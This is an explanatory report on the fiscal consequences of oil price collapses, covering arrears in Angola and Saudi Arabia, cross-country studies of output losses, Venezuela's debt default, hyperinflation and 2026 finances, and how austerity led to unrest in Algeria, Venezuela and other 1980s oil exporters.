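The kwanza's fall caused part of the rise in Angola's debt. A dollar cost about 98 kwanzas in mid-2014 and 166 by April 2016, which raised the kwanza value of the country's dollar debts by about 70%. Angola had also borrowed from China against future oil shipments. When the oil price halves, a government has to ship twice as many barrels to make the same payment on such a loan, which leaves fewer to sell for its budget.

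Angola also left contractors and suppliers unpaid. Governments are tempted to run up these overdue bills, or arrears, because they need no lender's approval and often pay no interest. Arrears may also be missing from the official deficit if the accounts record only cash payments. Unpaid contractors fall behind on their own loans and wages, which leaves banks with bad debts and adds to the government's second-round loss. Angola still had arrears in December 2018, when it agreed a $3.7 billion loan programme with the IMF that included a plan to clear them.

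Saudi Arabia delayed payments to its construction companies in 2015 and 2016, even though the government had large savings. The Saudi Binladin Group, one of the largest of these companies, laid off tens of thousands of workers. The government later paid tens of billions of riyals to settle old bills. The official deficit for 2015 therefore probably understates the gap between the government's revenue and what it had committed to spend that year.

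Many exporters came out of the slump with more debt than they had before it. Wheeler and colleagues found that average government debt in energy-exporting emerging and developing economies rose from 27% of GDP in 2013 to 50% in 2019. Their budgets were close to balance in 2013 but had an average deficit of 2.7% of GDP in 2019, just before the pandemic made oil prices collapse again.

### Did buffers and floating currencies help?

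In 2018 the World Bank reviewed 31 oil exporters and found that growth had slowed in nearly 70% of them in 2015 and 2016. Countries with floating currencies and a wider range of exports held up better. Those with floating currencies also kept their reserves steadier, although their currencies fell more sharply at first. In the underlying study, Stocker and colleagues also found that exporters with relatively large fiscal buffers fared better.

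The IMF study by Grigoli and colleagues tested this more directly. It began with 26 countries whose oil exports exceeded 8% of GDP in 2013. It compared the size of each economy in 2016 with the IMF staff forecast from autumn 2014, before most of the price fall. This helps separate the effect of cheap oil from troubles that forecasters already expected.

Conditions before the shock explained about half of the differences between countries. Economies did better if they had stronger budgets, larger foreign currency reserves, more varied exports, a history of stable prices and a more flexible exchange rate. Surprisingly, countries that depended more on oil did not lose more growth than other exporters in the group.

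Wheeler and colleagues found, however, that budget balances worsened more in countries that relied more on oil revenue. A government with large savings can protect growth for a few years by continuing to spend when its revenue collapses, but its budget balance gets much worse. Saudi Arabia's economy still grew by about 3.4% in 2015, the year of its record deficit.

These comparisons probably overstate how much a country could gain just by floating its currency. Trésor-Economics (2017), a French Treasury publication, linked a country's choice of exchange rate system to the characteristics of its economy. A country that exports almost nothing but oil has little to gain from making its other exports cheaper, so it is more likely to choose a peg. It would also suffer badly from an oil slump whether its currency was pegged or floating.

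The IMF study left South Sudan and Yemen out of its main analysis because they were at war, and left out Libya and Syria because it lacked data on them. Its results therefore describe exporters that stayed reasonably intact, and may miss some of the worst outcomes.

### How much output earlier price falls cost

Wheeler and colleagues used data on 155 emerging and developing economies, including 36 energy exporters, from 1970 to 2018. They separated price falls caused mainly by weak demand, as in 2008, from those caused mainly by extra supply, as in 1985–86 and 2014–16.

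After a supply-driven fall in the oil price, output in the energy exporters was about 0.5% lower in the first year than it would otherwise have been. Almost three-quarters of that loss remained in the third year, and investment was still 1.4% below its expected level. After falls driven by weak demand, exporters regained the lost output within three years as the oil price recovered. Exporters with flexible exchange rates, low debt and more varied exports lost less.

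A few months later, two members of the same team published a much larger figure in *Implications of Cheap Oil for Emerging Markets* (Kabundi and Ohnsorge 2020). They found that output in energy exporters was still 9% below its expected path five years after a supply-driven price fall. Their sample covered nearly the same countries and years, with 34 energy exporters among 153 economies.

The longer period explains only part of the gap, since the first study showed the loss shrinking by the third year. The two studies also modeled the shock differently, with the first counting every year of a price collapse and the second counting only the year in which the fall began.

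The 9% figure is also based on only two supply-driven collapses, so the 34 exporters provide far less independent evidence than 34 separate cases would. The data end in 2018, only four years after 2014, so the five-year estimate seems to depend on the 1980s alone, and five years after 1985 was 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

There is fairly good evidence that supply-driven price falls do lasting damage, because both studies found it and the oil price stayed low for years. The size of the damage is much less certain, and for a single country it could easily be several times larger or smaller than either study's average.

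### Where the budgets stand in 2025 and 2026

Saudi Arabia has not returned to regular surpluses. Its deficit more than doubled in 2025 to 276.6 billion riyals, or 5.5% of GDP, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Budget deficit hits record 94.9 billion riyals in Q4*. Bloomberg's economists put the fiscal breakeven price that year at $97 a barrel, or $114 including the sovereign wealth fund's domestic spending. Brent was trading at about $71 when the deficit figures came out in February 2026.

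The kingdom then lost output as well. Oil activity shrank by 14.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027 as growth set to rebound*. Meanwhile, the conflict with Yemen's Houthi movement brought missile and drone attacks on Saudi territory. Oil revenue in the third quarter was 23% lower than a year earlier, Arab News reported in *Saudi Arabia posts $22.38bn budget deficit in Q3*.

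Non-oil revenue rose by 20% in that quarter, so total revenue fell by only about 4%. In 2015, when oil supplied nearly three-quarters of revenue, the government had much less other income to offset a fall in oil revenue. Only part of the increase in non-oil revenue came from taxes. Over the first nine months, taxes on goods and services grew by 4%, while a category of "other revenues" grew by 22%.

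The Saudi government expects a deficit of 245 billion riyals for 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). This looks optimistic, because the deficit had already reached 244.3 billion by the end of September. To meet the estimate, the government would have to nearly balance its budget in the last quarter, with revenue 28% higher than in the third. If the last quarter resembled the third, the deficit for the year would be close to 330 billion riyals.

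Saudi Arabia now covers its deficits mainly by borrowing. According to Fakti.bg's *Saudi Arabia approves budget with a $50.7 billion deficit*, its debt should reach 1.733 trillion riyals at the end of 2026. That is about twelve times its 2015 level but still moderate, at roughly a third of GDP. About 90% of the debt carries fixed interest rates, so higher world rates raise the cost only gradually, as the government borrows more and refinances old debt.

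Saudi Arabia's interest and other financing costs rose by 38% in the first nine months of 2026, though they were only about 5% of spending. The 2027 budget allows for another 31% rise and offsets it by cutting utility subsidies, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026).

The government plans further deficits in 2027, 2028 and 2029. It expects debt to reach 35.9% of GDP at the end of 2027, below its own ceiling of 40%. If it borrows the full amount of the 2028 and 2029 deficits, the economy will have to grow by about 7% over those two years, including inflation, to keep debt below the ceiling.

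The Saudi government can't draw on all of the central bank's $493 billion in reserves to cover deficits, because they also support the riyal's peg. The government expects its own reserves at the bank to be about 399 billion riyals ($106 billion) at the end of 2027, about twice the deficit planned for that year.

Nigeria's attempt to hold the naira above its market rate ended more abruptly. The country had returned to several official exchange rates after 2017, and in June 2023 a new government let the naira fall. A dollar cost about 460 naira before and about 1,500 in 2025. As in 1986, the fall helped the budget at the expense of Nigerians, who paid much more for food and fuel.

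## Venezuela's fiscal breakdown

Venezuela entered the 2014 price collapse with vast oil reserves, more than $100 billion of foreign debt and almost no financial buffer. Its government cut imports to keep paying foreign creditors and created money to pay its bills at home, but it still defaulted. By 2020 output per person had fallen by 73%, the largest decline ever recorded outside war, revolution or state collapse, according to the Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research.

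### Deficits at $100 a barrel

Between 1960 and 2016, oil provided on average almost 60% of Venezuela's government revenue and made up about 90% of its exports, according to Restuccia's *The History of Venezuela*. Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 until his death in 2013, governed during the longest oil boom in the country's history. Public spending rose from 26% of GDP in 1999 to 48% in 2014.

Much of the oil money never passed through the budget. In 2005 the government let the state oil company, PDVSA, keep some of its dollars out of the central bank. It also set up a development fund, FONDEN, to collect the extra income when oil sold for more than the budget assumed. Chávez spent FONDEN's money as he liked. FONDEN received as much as $110 billion. Funds set up with China received another $54 billion, which Venezuela had to repay in oil.

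The government's deficit, including these funds and PDVSA, was an estimated 1.6% of GDP in 2006, 18.6% in 2012 and 21.6% in 2014. In 2012, when Chávez was running for re-election, Venezuelan oil sold for an average of $103.50 a barrel, but the government spent as if the price were $174, which was in effect its fiscal breakeven price.

Restuccia's deficit estimates are much smaller. He estimates that the central government's deficit before interest averaged 3.3% of GDP between 2006 and 2016. He adds "transfers" of 5.2% of GDP, which he links mostly to loss-making public companies. He calculates these transfers as the amount needed to make the accounts balance, so they also contain the errors in his other figures. The government has published no detailed budget data since 2012, and every deficit figure for the years of the collapse is an estimate.

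According to the Economics Observatory, energy subsidies cost more than 10% of GDP in some years and accounted for over half the deficit. Petrol was so cheap that smugglers took an estimated 100,000 barrels a day to Colombia and Brazil. Governments had been afraid to raise its price since 1989, when an increase in petrol prices and bus fares set off deadly riots in Caracas.

Foreign debt rose from $27 billion in 2006 to $113 billion in 2012. Restuccia's data show external debt falling slightly relative to GDP between 2006 and 2016, but they exclude PDVSA's debts and many of the loans from China. They also convert dollar debts at the official exchange rate, although a dollar cost about 320 times as much on the black market at the end of 2016. Public debt was 6.3% of GDP at the official rate and more than 600% at the black market rate, and the real burden was somewhere in between.

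The government also made the country more dependent on imports. It expropriated more than a thousand companies, most of which later closed, and set the prices of thousands of goods, often below what they cost to make. When the dollars ran out, few domestic producers were left to replace what Venezuela could no longer buy abroad.

### Paying creditors before importers

The average price of Venezuelan oil fell from $88 a barrel in 2014 to about $44 in 2015 and $35 in 2016. Lenders who had competed to finance the government during the boom now refused to lend to it. Its debt payments averaged about $10 billion a year, not counting what it owed China.

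In 2015 Venezuela was about $40 billion short of the hard currency it needed. Cutting imports saved $10 billion and China provided $9 billion. The government raised $4 billion by swapping gold for cash and another $4 billion by letting the Dominican Republic and Jamaica settle their oil debts early at a discount. It used $3 billion of special reserve assets held at the International Monetary Fund and $3 billion of its other reserves, borrowed $2 billion through PDVSA's American refining company, Citgo, and sold $5 billion of other assets. More than half of the $40 billion came from assets that the government could sell or pledge only once.

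By 2016 Venezuela had little left to sell, so it stopped paying almost everyone except its bondholders. PDVSA's unpaid contractors reduced their work, and the company's output fell by about 300,000 barrels a day, which would have earned nearly $4 billion a year at 2016 prices. Not paying contractors saved money for a few months but then reduced the income meant for bondholders.

The government had reason to fear a default because creditors could have gone to court to seize PDVSA's oil cargoes or Citgo's refineries, and with them much of the remaining income.

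The trade, GDP and inflation figures in the table come from Venezuela's central bank, which published many of them only in 2019. The oil output figures are outside estimates that OPEC collects.

| Year | Oil exports, $ billion | Goods imports, $ billion | Oil output, million barrels a day | Change in GDP | Inflation during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 94 | 66 | 2.4 | +5.6% | 20% |
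| 2013 | 86 | 57 | 2.4 | +1.3% | 56% |
| 2014 | 72 | 47 | 2.4 | −3.9% | 69% |
| 2015 | 35 | 33 | 2.4 | −6.2% | 181% |
| 2016 | 26 | 16 | 2.2 | −17.0% | 274% |
| 2017 | 31 | 12 | 1.9 | −15.7% | 863% |

Other estimates differ, especially for inflation. Restuccia puts it above 500% in 2016, and in October of that year the IMF forecast 720%. The opposition-led National Assembly calculated 2,616% for 2017, three times the central bank's figure. The Economics Observatory estimates that imports fell from over $80 billion in 2012 to around $10 billion in 2017. Its figures probably differ because they include services as well as goods.

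Oil income recovered by about $5 billion in 2017, but imports still fell by $4 billion because the government was using the dollars to pay its debts. Food, medicine and spare parts became scarce. In November 2016, a Venezuelan on the minimum wage already had to work five hours to buy a pound of sugar.

### Why new money bought less and less

At home, the government covered its deficit by having the central bank create bolívares for the treasury and lend them to PDVSA. PDVSA needed the loans largely because, as in Nigeria, the official exchange rate gave it too little local money for its dollars to cover wages and taxes. At the end of 2016, the central bank's lowest rate was about 10 bolívares for a dollar that sold for over 3,000 on the black market. The government kept the rate partly because it used cheap dollars to reward its allies.

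A government can buy goods with new money only if people are willing to hold the currency. Suppose the bolívares in circulation can buy 100 baskets of goods. If the government increases the money supply by 10% in a month and prices also rise by 10%, the new money buys 9.1 baskets (10 ÷ 1.1). Everyone who held bolívares that month pays for those baskets, because their money now buys less. Economists call this loss an inflation tax.

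People can avoid the tax by getting rid of their bolívares. Caracas Chronicles' *Post-Maduro Economic Management Leaves Structural Flaws Untouched* describes businesses and households rushing to exchange them for dollars, stock or anything else that keeps its value. If people in the example hold only 50 baskets' worth of money, the government has to increase the amount of money by 22% a month to get the same 9.1 baskets.

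Inflation also reduces the value of ordinary taxes, because people pay them some time after the sale or income being taxed. Suppose a shop collects sales tax worth 30 baskets of goods in March and pays it to the government in May. The payment is worth about 25 baskets when it arrives if inflation is 10% a month, and about 20 if inflation is 22%.

The government has now lost another 4.7 baskets. To replace these too, it must increase the amount of money by 38% a month. People then hold even less money, and the next tax payment is worth less again. The table shows where this can lead, using invented figures for how much money people hold.

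| Monthly inflation | Baskets all money can buy | Baskets new money buys | Baskets taxes buy two months late | Total for the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9.1 | 24.8 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 24 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The government can buy 37% less when it increases the money supply by 50% a month than when it increases it by 10%. It can protect the value of its tax revenue a little by collecting taxes sooner, and in September 2018 Venezuela began making large companies pay sales tax every week.

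The Economics Observatory reports that the central bank regularly increased the money supply by 20% to 30% a month during the collapse. By November 2017 prices were rising by 50% a month, which is the usual threshold for hyperinflation and would make prices 130 times as high after a year. Prices were rising faster than the money supply partly because Venezuelans were holding less of their money in bolívares, as in the example.

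Restuccia dates the hyperinflation to 2016, when monthly inflation passed 20%, though by the definition of 50% a month it began in late 2017. He estimates that the government and its transfers needed financing of 6% of GDP a year between 2006 and 2016. The inflation tax supplied 5.5% and growth in the money stock relative to GDP another 1.4%, while debt fell slightly relative to GDP. By his figures, money creation covered the whole gap, but his data omit PDVSA and Chinese loans, which must have covered some of it.

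### Default and deep cuts

In August 2017 the United States barred Americans from most new lending to the Venezuelan government and PDVSA. In November Maduro announced that he would restructure the debt, and Venezuela missed payments on its bonds. The government had paid creditors tens of billions of dollars since 2014, at the expense of imports, and still lost access to credit.

Default stopped most debt payments but did not close the domestic budget deficit. The IMF put the deficit at roughly 30% of GDP in 2018. Oil output averaged 1.4 million barrels a day that year, so exports brought in only about $30 billion even though the world oil price had risen. Official inflation reached 130,060%, while the National Assembly put it at about 1.7 million percent.

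From late 2018 the government cut spending sharply, mainly by letting public wages and pensions fall far behind prices. In early 2019 it made banks deposit nearly all their new funds with the central bank, which left them with little to lend. It relaxed price and currency controls and let Venezuelans use dollars in shops. The IMF estimated that the deficit fell to about 10% of GDP in 2019.

The central bank reported inflation of 9,586% in 2019, 2,960% in 2020, 686% in 2021 and 234% in 2022. The rate fell further to 190% in 2023 and about 48% in 2024. Spending had been cut and use of the dollar had spread, which the Economics Observatory overlooked when it wrote that the policies behind the collapse "remain in place".

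When wages are frozen, inflation can cut real government spending without an announcement. Venezuela's monthly minimum wage has been 130 bolívares since 2022, according to ABC Color's *Venezuela registró una inflación del 6,2 % en octubre* (2026). It was worth about $30 when the government set it and is now worth a few cents. The government also pays bonuses of $240 a month, but these don't count towards workers' other employment benefits.

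### What caused the collapse

Economists broadly agree that the Venezuelan government mismanaged the boom, but they disagree about how much of this damage it caused. They disagree mainly about the years after August 2017, when US sanctions, a default and a collapsing oil industry overlapped.

Ricardo Hausmann and his colleagues at Harvard blame the policies adopted during the boom, and their best evidence is that the collapse began before any broad sanctions. Imports had already fallen by three-quarters between 2012 and 2016, GDP had shrunk by about a quarter in three years, and banks and bond investors had stopped lending on normal terms. In May 2017 Goldman Sachs paid about 31 cents on the dollar for $2.8 billion of PDVSA bonds, so investors already thought a default was likely.

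Restuccia's data end in 2016, so they also predate the sanctions. He finds that the government needed more financing when oil prices were high, and argues that the problem was how it used the money, since Norway managed its oil income well. He calculates that if the Venezuelan state had made none of the transfers since 1961, it would have had savings of more than 180% of GDP by 2016.

That figure is best read as an illustration, because Restuccia holds inflation, growth and the rest of the budget constant. A government that saved so much would have had little need to print money. Some of the transfers may also have paid for things the state would have had to buy another way.

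The fall in the oil price explains when the crisis began but not how bad it became. Every oil exporter faced the same fall, and even the larger of the two World Bank estimates of the average output loss after such a fall is 9% over five years. World oil prices then rose by about 60% between 2016 and 2018, but Venezuela's oil income rose by only about 15% because it was producing much less oil.

PDVSA had been losing capacity for years. The government had replaced its technical experts with political allies and taken the money the company needed for investment. The Economics Observatory reports that total output fell from about 3 million barrels a day around 2000 to 2.3 million before the crisis. Joint ventures with foreign companies were producing more low-quality crude, which hid a much steeper fall in output from PDVSA's own, more profitable fields.

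The economist Francisco Rodríguez has the best evidence that the 2017 sanctions contributed to the fall in Venezuela's oil output. He compared Venezuela with Colombia, where output also fell after 2014 as companies cut investment. After August 2017, Colombian output stabilised while Venezuela's fell much faster. Venezuelan output fell by 11% in 2017 and 29% in 2018, which fits his account. A company that cannot borrow or refinance its debts has trouble paying the contractors who keep its wells running.

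Hausmann and other critics of this comparison say that Colombia's oil industry was in far better condition. In November 2017 Venezuela also defaulted, and Maduro put a general with no oil industry experience in charge of PDVSA while prosecutors arrested dozens of its managers. Because the sanctions, the default and the purge came within about three months of each other, a comparison with one country cannot separate their effects.

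Mark Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs argued in 2019 that the sanctions had greatly harmed ordinary Venezuelans and cost many lives. The economic part of their argument is strong, since Venezuela paid for nearly all its imported food and medicine with oil dollars. The sanctions also made it very hard to restructure the debt, the usual way out of a default. Their claim about deaths is weaker, because hospitals were already short of medicine in 2016 and it is hard to know how mortality would have changed without the sanctions.

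The evidence that the later sanctions reduced oil output is much clearer. In January 2019 the United States cut PDVSA off from the American market, which had been its main source of cash. A year later it threatened foreign companies that traded Venezuelan oil. According to the Economics Observatory, output fell from 1.5 million barrels a day before the 2019 sanctions to 337,000 in June 2020, and PDVSA had to sell through intermediaries who took a large cut. The pandemic reduced demand everywhere that spring, but few other producers lost close to three-quarters of their output.

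Restuccia finds that output per person fell by 30% between 2013 and 2016. The Economics Observatory puts the total fall at 61% by the end of the decade and 73% by 2020. About two-fifths of the eventual decline therefore came before the first broad sanctions, and by then the money printing that led to hyperinflation was well under way. Sanctions probably made a very severe depression deeper and longer, especially after 2019. It remains uncertain how much of the decline in 2017 and 2018 they caused.

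### How the government survived

Maduro stayed in power for more than eight years after the default. He stopped paying most creditors, let inflation shrink the wage bill and sold oil and gold to buyers willing to evade sanctions. The spread of the dollar let people with savings or relatives abroad buy food without the state's help.

Maduro also protected the people who could remove him. Military officers and political allies had access to cheap dollars, and officers ran important state companies. When the opposition won a large majority in the legislature in December 2015, the Supreme Court blocked its decisions. The authorities suspended a recall referendum in 2016 and declared Maduro the winner of disputed elections in 2018 and 2024. The government stayed in power after losing most of its revenue because it controlled the courts, the elections and the army.

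More than 7.7 million Venezuelans, about a quarter of the population, have emigrated since the crisis began, most to other South American countries and many on foot. They were mostly of working age, so the state lost taxpayers, but it also had fewer people to feed and fewer opponents at home. Many emigrants sent money back.

Emigration also complicates the output figures. *Gobierno publica Venezuela Renace, Programa Nacional para la Recuperación y la Prosperidad* (González, 2026) reports that real GDP in the official accounts was 64% lower in 2025 than in 2012. The Economics Observatory puts the fall in output per person at 74% between 2013 and 2023. If the population shrank, output per person should have fallen by less than total output. Growth after 2023 explains some of the gap, but the official accounts still seem to show a milder collapse.

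A foreign military operation eventually removed Maduro. The United States began blockading Venezuelan oil shipments in December 2025, according to *BCV Reports 3rd Straight Month of Single-Digit Inflation in Venezuela* (2026) in Orinoco Tribune, an outlet sympathetic to his government. On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. They took the couple to New York to face federal drug trafficking charges, as América TeVé reported in *Venezuela reporta que su deuda externa pública y de PDVSA asciende a* (2026).

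The movement Chávez founded is still in power. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and has cooperated with Washington, which lifted its sanctions on her. American officials control how her government spends its oil income. Caracas Chronicles explains this arrangement as a way to stop the money from disappearing, as half of it did under Maduro.

### The interim government's finances

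In November 2026 the interim government published its first broad set of economic accounts in years. Public debt was $237.5 billion at the end of 2025, about 242% of GDP. Bonds make up $110.1 billion of this, according to 2001online's *Deuda pública alcanza 237.544 millones de dólares* (2026). The government also owes $26.3 billion in arbitration cases, many of them over the expropriations, and $16.9 billion to the China Development Bank.

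Venezuela owes outsiders less than the headline figure of $237.5 billion, because at least $35 billion of PDVSA's debt is owed to other parts of the public sector, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *فنزويلا تكشف ديوناً بـ237.5 مليار دولار تمهيداً لإعادة هيكلتها* (2026). Without that portion, the debt is about $202 billion, or 206% of GDP. Unpaid interest on the bonds has reached $45.9 billion, so the debt kept growing long after the government stopped borrowing from bondholders.

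As in the boom, the central government's budget still looks much better than the state's overall finances because PDVSA bears costs that do not appear in it. In 2025 the central government had a surplus of 1.3% of GDP before interest, but the public sector as a whole had a deficit of 4%. PDVSA's fuel subsidies cost 5.1% of GDP, more than the entire public-sector deficit.

The government expects oil exports of $30.1 billion in 2026, about the same as in 2018. It expects net oil and gas revenue to rise from $12.8 billion in 2026 to $18.4 billion in 2031, according to La República's *Venezuela calcula deuda total en US$237.500 millones en medio de reestructuración* (2026). Unpaid bond interest alone is more than three and a half times the net revenue expected for 2026.

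These forecasts depend on nearly doubling oil output, from 1.21 million barrels a day in 2026 to 2.27 million in 2031, and then raising it to 2.91 million in 2036. That would take about $160 billion of investment over the decade. PDVSA is supposed to provide $75 billion of it, although the company cannot pay its existing suppliers. Even if the plan succeeds, the government expects to run deficits before interest payments until 2030.

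Inflation has improved faster. It was 475% in 2025, and prices rose by 32.6% in January 2026 alone. In May, Caracas Chronicles criticized the central bank for still printing money and wasting dollars on an artificial exchange rate. Monthly inflation rose again to 19.9% in July, after two earthquakes on 24 June, but then fell every month to 3.7% in November. Prices in November were still about four times as high as a year earlier, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Venezuela's Inflation Falls to 3.7% in November, Lowest in 26 Months* (2026).

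The central bank credits the improvement to a better budget balance, steadier foreign income and limits on how much money it creates, according to Últimas Noticias' *BCV reporta inflación de 3,7 % en noviembre* (2026). This is plausible because more oil dollars reduce the need to print bolívares and the incentive to get rid of them. According to Delcy Rodríguez, the gap between the official and black market exchange rates also narrowed, from more than 140% in January to about 12% in recent weeks.

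The government forecasts inflation of 309% for the whole of 2026, which would require prices to rise by 14.2% in December. If prices rise as fast in December as in November, the figure will be about 271%. Orinoco Tribune called the IMF's October forecast of 467.9% inaccurate, but that forecast was for the average over the year, which includes the much higher rates of the first months. For 2027 the government forecasts 72%.

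Earthquake recovery will compete with debt payments for the money. Rodríguez put the damage at about $20 billion, roughly a sixth of the economy, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan* (2026). She hopes restructuring the debt will help Venezuela obtain $10 billion to $17 billion from international lenders and other governments, according to Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026).

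Creditors may hesitate to settle with an unelected government. An adviser to the opposition leader María Corina Machado argues that the current government has no right to restructure the debt, and says that a Machado government would audit the debt's legitimacy. Machado wants a presidential election in July 2027. Rodríguez has promised one but not set a date, according to NTN24's *Delcy Rodríguez dice que buscará acuerdo "amistoso" para reestructurar deuda de Venezuela* (2026).

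## When budget cuts turn into unrest, coups or survival

A government that loses much of its oil revenue has to decide who will bear the cuts. In the 1980s, many of Saudi Arabia's cuts fell on foreign workers, contractors and aid recipients, and the monarchy faced no serious revolt over them. Algeria and Venezuela cut what their own citizens received, and soldiers eventually shot at crowds in both capitals.

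### Who turns against a government that cuts

Households feel budget cuts as higher prices for bread, petrol and bus fares, or as lost jobs and worse services. Price rises are especially dangerous because they affect millions of people on the same day, which makes it easier for them to protest together than when a hiring freeze hurts people one at a time.

Cuts can also split the people who run the state. Many rentier states rely on clientelism, in which leaders hand out jobs, contracts and favours in return for political support. When there is less to hand out, politicians and officials fight over what remains, and the losers have a reason to back a rival. According to Martijn Vlaskamp's *Pathways to instability* (2025), as Nigeria's oil income fell, senior officials used bribes to keep their posts and junior officials turned to corruption to make up for lost earnings. Army officers cited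 this corruption when they overthrew the elected government in December 1983.

Soldiers can remove a government even if nobody is protesting. They may act because their pay is late, because they think the government is failing, or because politicians have ordered them to fire on civilians. Riots increase the risk of a coup because a government that needs the army to clear the streets also depends on it to stay in office.

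Many of the governments that ran into trouble in the 1980s had put off cuts for years by borrowing. This kept the public quiet for a while, but when the loans stopped, the governments had to make large cuts at once while also servicing their debts.

### Algeria, October 1988

Algeria's ruling party, the National Liberation Front (FLN), had governed alone since independence in 1962. It used oil and gas income to fund free education and health care, and most working Algerians had jobs in the public sector. When prices fell, the government cut spending and privatised state companies, which led to mass layoffs. Vlaskamp notes that the elite ended up owning many of these companies. Meanwhile, the population was young and growing fast, so more people needed work each year.

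By the summer of 1988 basic foods were scarce and expensive. Strikes spread from an industrial zone outside Algiers in late September, and on 4 and 5 October young people in the capital attacked shops, ministries and FLN offices. President Chadli Bendjedid declared a state of siege and sent in the army, which fired on demonstrators. The government acknowledged 159 deaths, while hospital staff and other unofficial sources estimated about 500.

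The protesters soon demanded an end to one-party rule as well as relief from austerity. Chadli promised political reform, and a new constitution in February 1989 allowed other parties. The FLN hoped to win free elections, but the Islamic Salvation Front, an Islamist party, won the 1990 local elections and took a commanding lead in the first round of the parliamentary election in December 1991. The following month the army forced Chadli out and cancelled the second round. The civil war that followed lasted about a decade and killed at least 100,000 people.

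More than two years passed between the 1986 price crash and the riots, and another three before the coup. The loss of oil income helps explain why the FLN was so unpopular in 1988, but it explains the civil war much less well, because the war also depended on how the government opened up politics and on the army's decision to reverse the election result.

### Venezuela, February 1989

Venezuela had one of the most stable democracies in South America, with two large parties that took turns in office. Through the first half of the 1980s, its governments borrowed and delayed reforms, partly because unions and business leaders opposed the changes. Carlos Andrés Pérez, who had been president during the oil boom of the 1970s, won the December 1988 election, and many voters expected the boom years to return.

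Two weeks after taking office in February 1989, Pérez instead announced an austerity programme backed by the IMF. Petrol prices rose sharply on 26 February. The government had allowed bus operators to raise fares by 30%, but on the morning of 27 February commuters in Guarenas, a town east of Caracas, found that many drivers were charging much more. They rioted, and within hours people were looting shops in the capital and other cities.

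The government suspended constitutional rights and called in the army. Venezuelans call the riots and the crackdown the *Caracazo*. Officials counted 276 deaths, but the true number is unknown. Vlaskamp puts it in the hundreds, possibly thousands.

Pérez remained president, but many Venezuelans lost trust in both main parties. In 1992 military officers tried twice to overthrow him and failed. Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez led the first attempt. Congress removed Pérez in 1993 over the misuse of public funds, and Chávez won the presidency in 1998.

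Algeria and Venezuela had both saved too little during the boom and had to cut spending when they could no longer borrow enough. The unrest forced Algeria's single party to allow competition, while in Venezuela it discredited parties that had competed for thirty years.

### Twenty-nine oil exporters in the 1980s

Algeria and Venezuela are well known because things went badly there, so we can't judge from them how often a loss of oil income leads to a crisis. Vlaskamp compared them with other exporters to find out why the 1980s oil glut, an oversupply that pushed prices down, destabilised some countries and not others.

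He included countries where oil had provided at least 10% of GDP or 20% of exports in the early 1980s. He left out trading and refining centres such as the Bahamas, but included Norway even though it fell just short. This gave him 29 countries.

Vlaskamp then asked four yes-or-no questions about each country:

- Did it have less than $2,000 of oil income per person while oil exports exceeded 10% of GDP? Eighteen countries did.
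- Was politics highly clientelist? He used expert ratings from the V-Dem democracy project, which run from 0 to 1, and counted the five countries above 0.75. Norway scored 0.027 and Nigeria 0.904.
- Did a relatively large share of social and infrastructure spending benefit the whole population, rather than favoured groups? Seven countries qualified.
- Did Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, class the country as free? Five countries were free.

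To decide whether the glut had destabilised a country, he looked for violence, unrest, weakened institutions or sudden political change over the whole decade. He counted a country only if it had become less stable than in the early 1980s and falling oil prices had contributed. Eleven countries met both conditions.

His method, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of answers that usually go with an outcome. This suits political crises, because a condition may matter only alongside another one, and different combinations may lead to the same result. Two ratios measure how well a combination fits:

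*consistency = destabilised countries with the combination ÷ all countries with the combination*

*coverage = destabilised countries with the combination ÷ all destabilised countries*

All 11 destabilised countries had low oil income per person and depended heavily on oil. Ten of them also had one of the three political features.

| Group | Countries | Destabilised | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
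| Low income, high dependence, highly clientelist | Cameroon, Congo Republic, Mexico, Nigeria | 4 of 4 | 100% | 36% |
| Low income, high dependence, broad public spending | Algeria, Iran, Soviet Union, Tunisia | 3 of 4 (not Iran) | 75% | 27% |
| Low income, high dependence, politically free | Ecuador, Trinidad and Tobago, Venezuela | 3 of 3 | 100% | 27% |
| Low income, high dependence, none of these features | Angola, Bahrain, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Iraq, Malaysia | 1 of 7 (Gabon) | 14% | 9% |
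| Higher oil income or lower dependence | Albania, China, Kuwait, Libya, Norway, Oman, Peru, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, United Arab Emirates | 0 of 11 | 0% | 0% |

In the clientelist African states, governments had borrowed against future oil income and used the money to buy support. After the crash they accepted IMF programmes under which many public employees lost their jobs, but which largely spared the people at the top. Congo's government proposed cutting student grants and civil service pay, which led to strikes and protests. By 1991 it was promising pay rises it could not afford. A national conference that year set up multiparty elections, which President Denis Sassou-Nguesso lost. His old network survived, and he regained power after a civil war.

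Mexico's crisis began earlier, with its debt default in 1982. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, in power since 1929, only just passed 50% in the official results of the 1988 presidential election, which it probably rigged. The party lost its first state governorship in 1989 and the presidency in 2000.

Governments that spent more broadly feared taking benefits away from the public. Tunisia raised the price of bread, then imposed curfews and martial law in response to riots in January 1984. In 1987 the prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had the 83-year-old president, Habib Bourguiba, declared unfit to rule and took his place without bloodshed. Soviet leaders avoided most cuts and borrowed abroad instead.

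In the politically free countries, opponents had more room to organise. Voters in Trinidad and Tobago gave the opposition 33 of the 36 seats in parliament in 1986, but the new government disappointed them too. In 1990 a small Islamist group took the prime minister hostage and looters ransacked the capital. The coup attempt failed and democracy survived. Vlaskamp thinks this was probably because the country's elites, unlike part of the Venezuelan army and elite, never lost faith in the democratic system.

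### Problems with the 1980s comparison

The near-perfect fit in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Vlaskamp considered oil's role when deciding which countries had been destabilised, then used dependence on oil to explain why they were. Peru, for example, hardly depended on oil and counted as stable despite its civil war, because oil had not caused the war.

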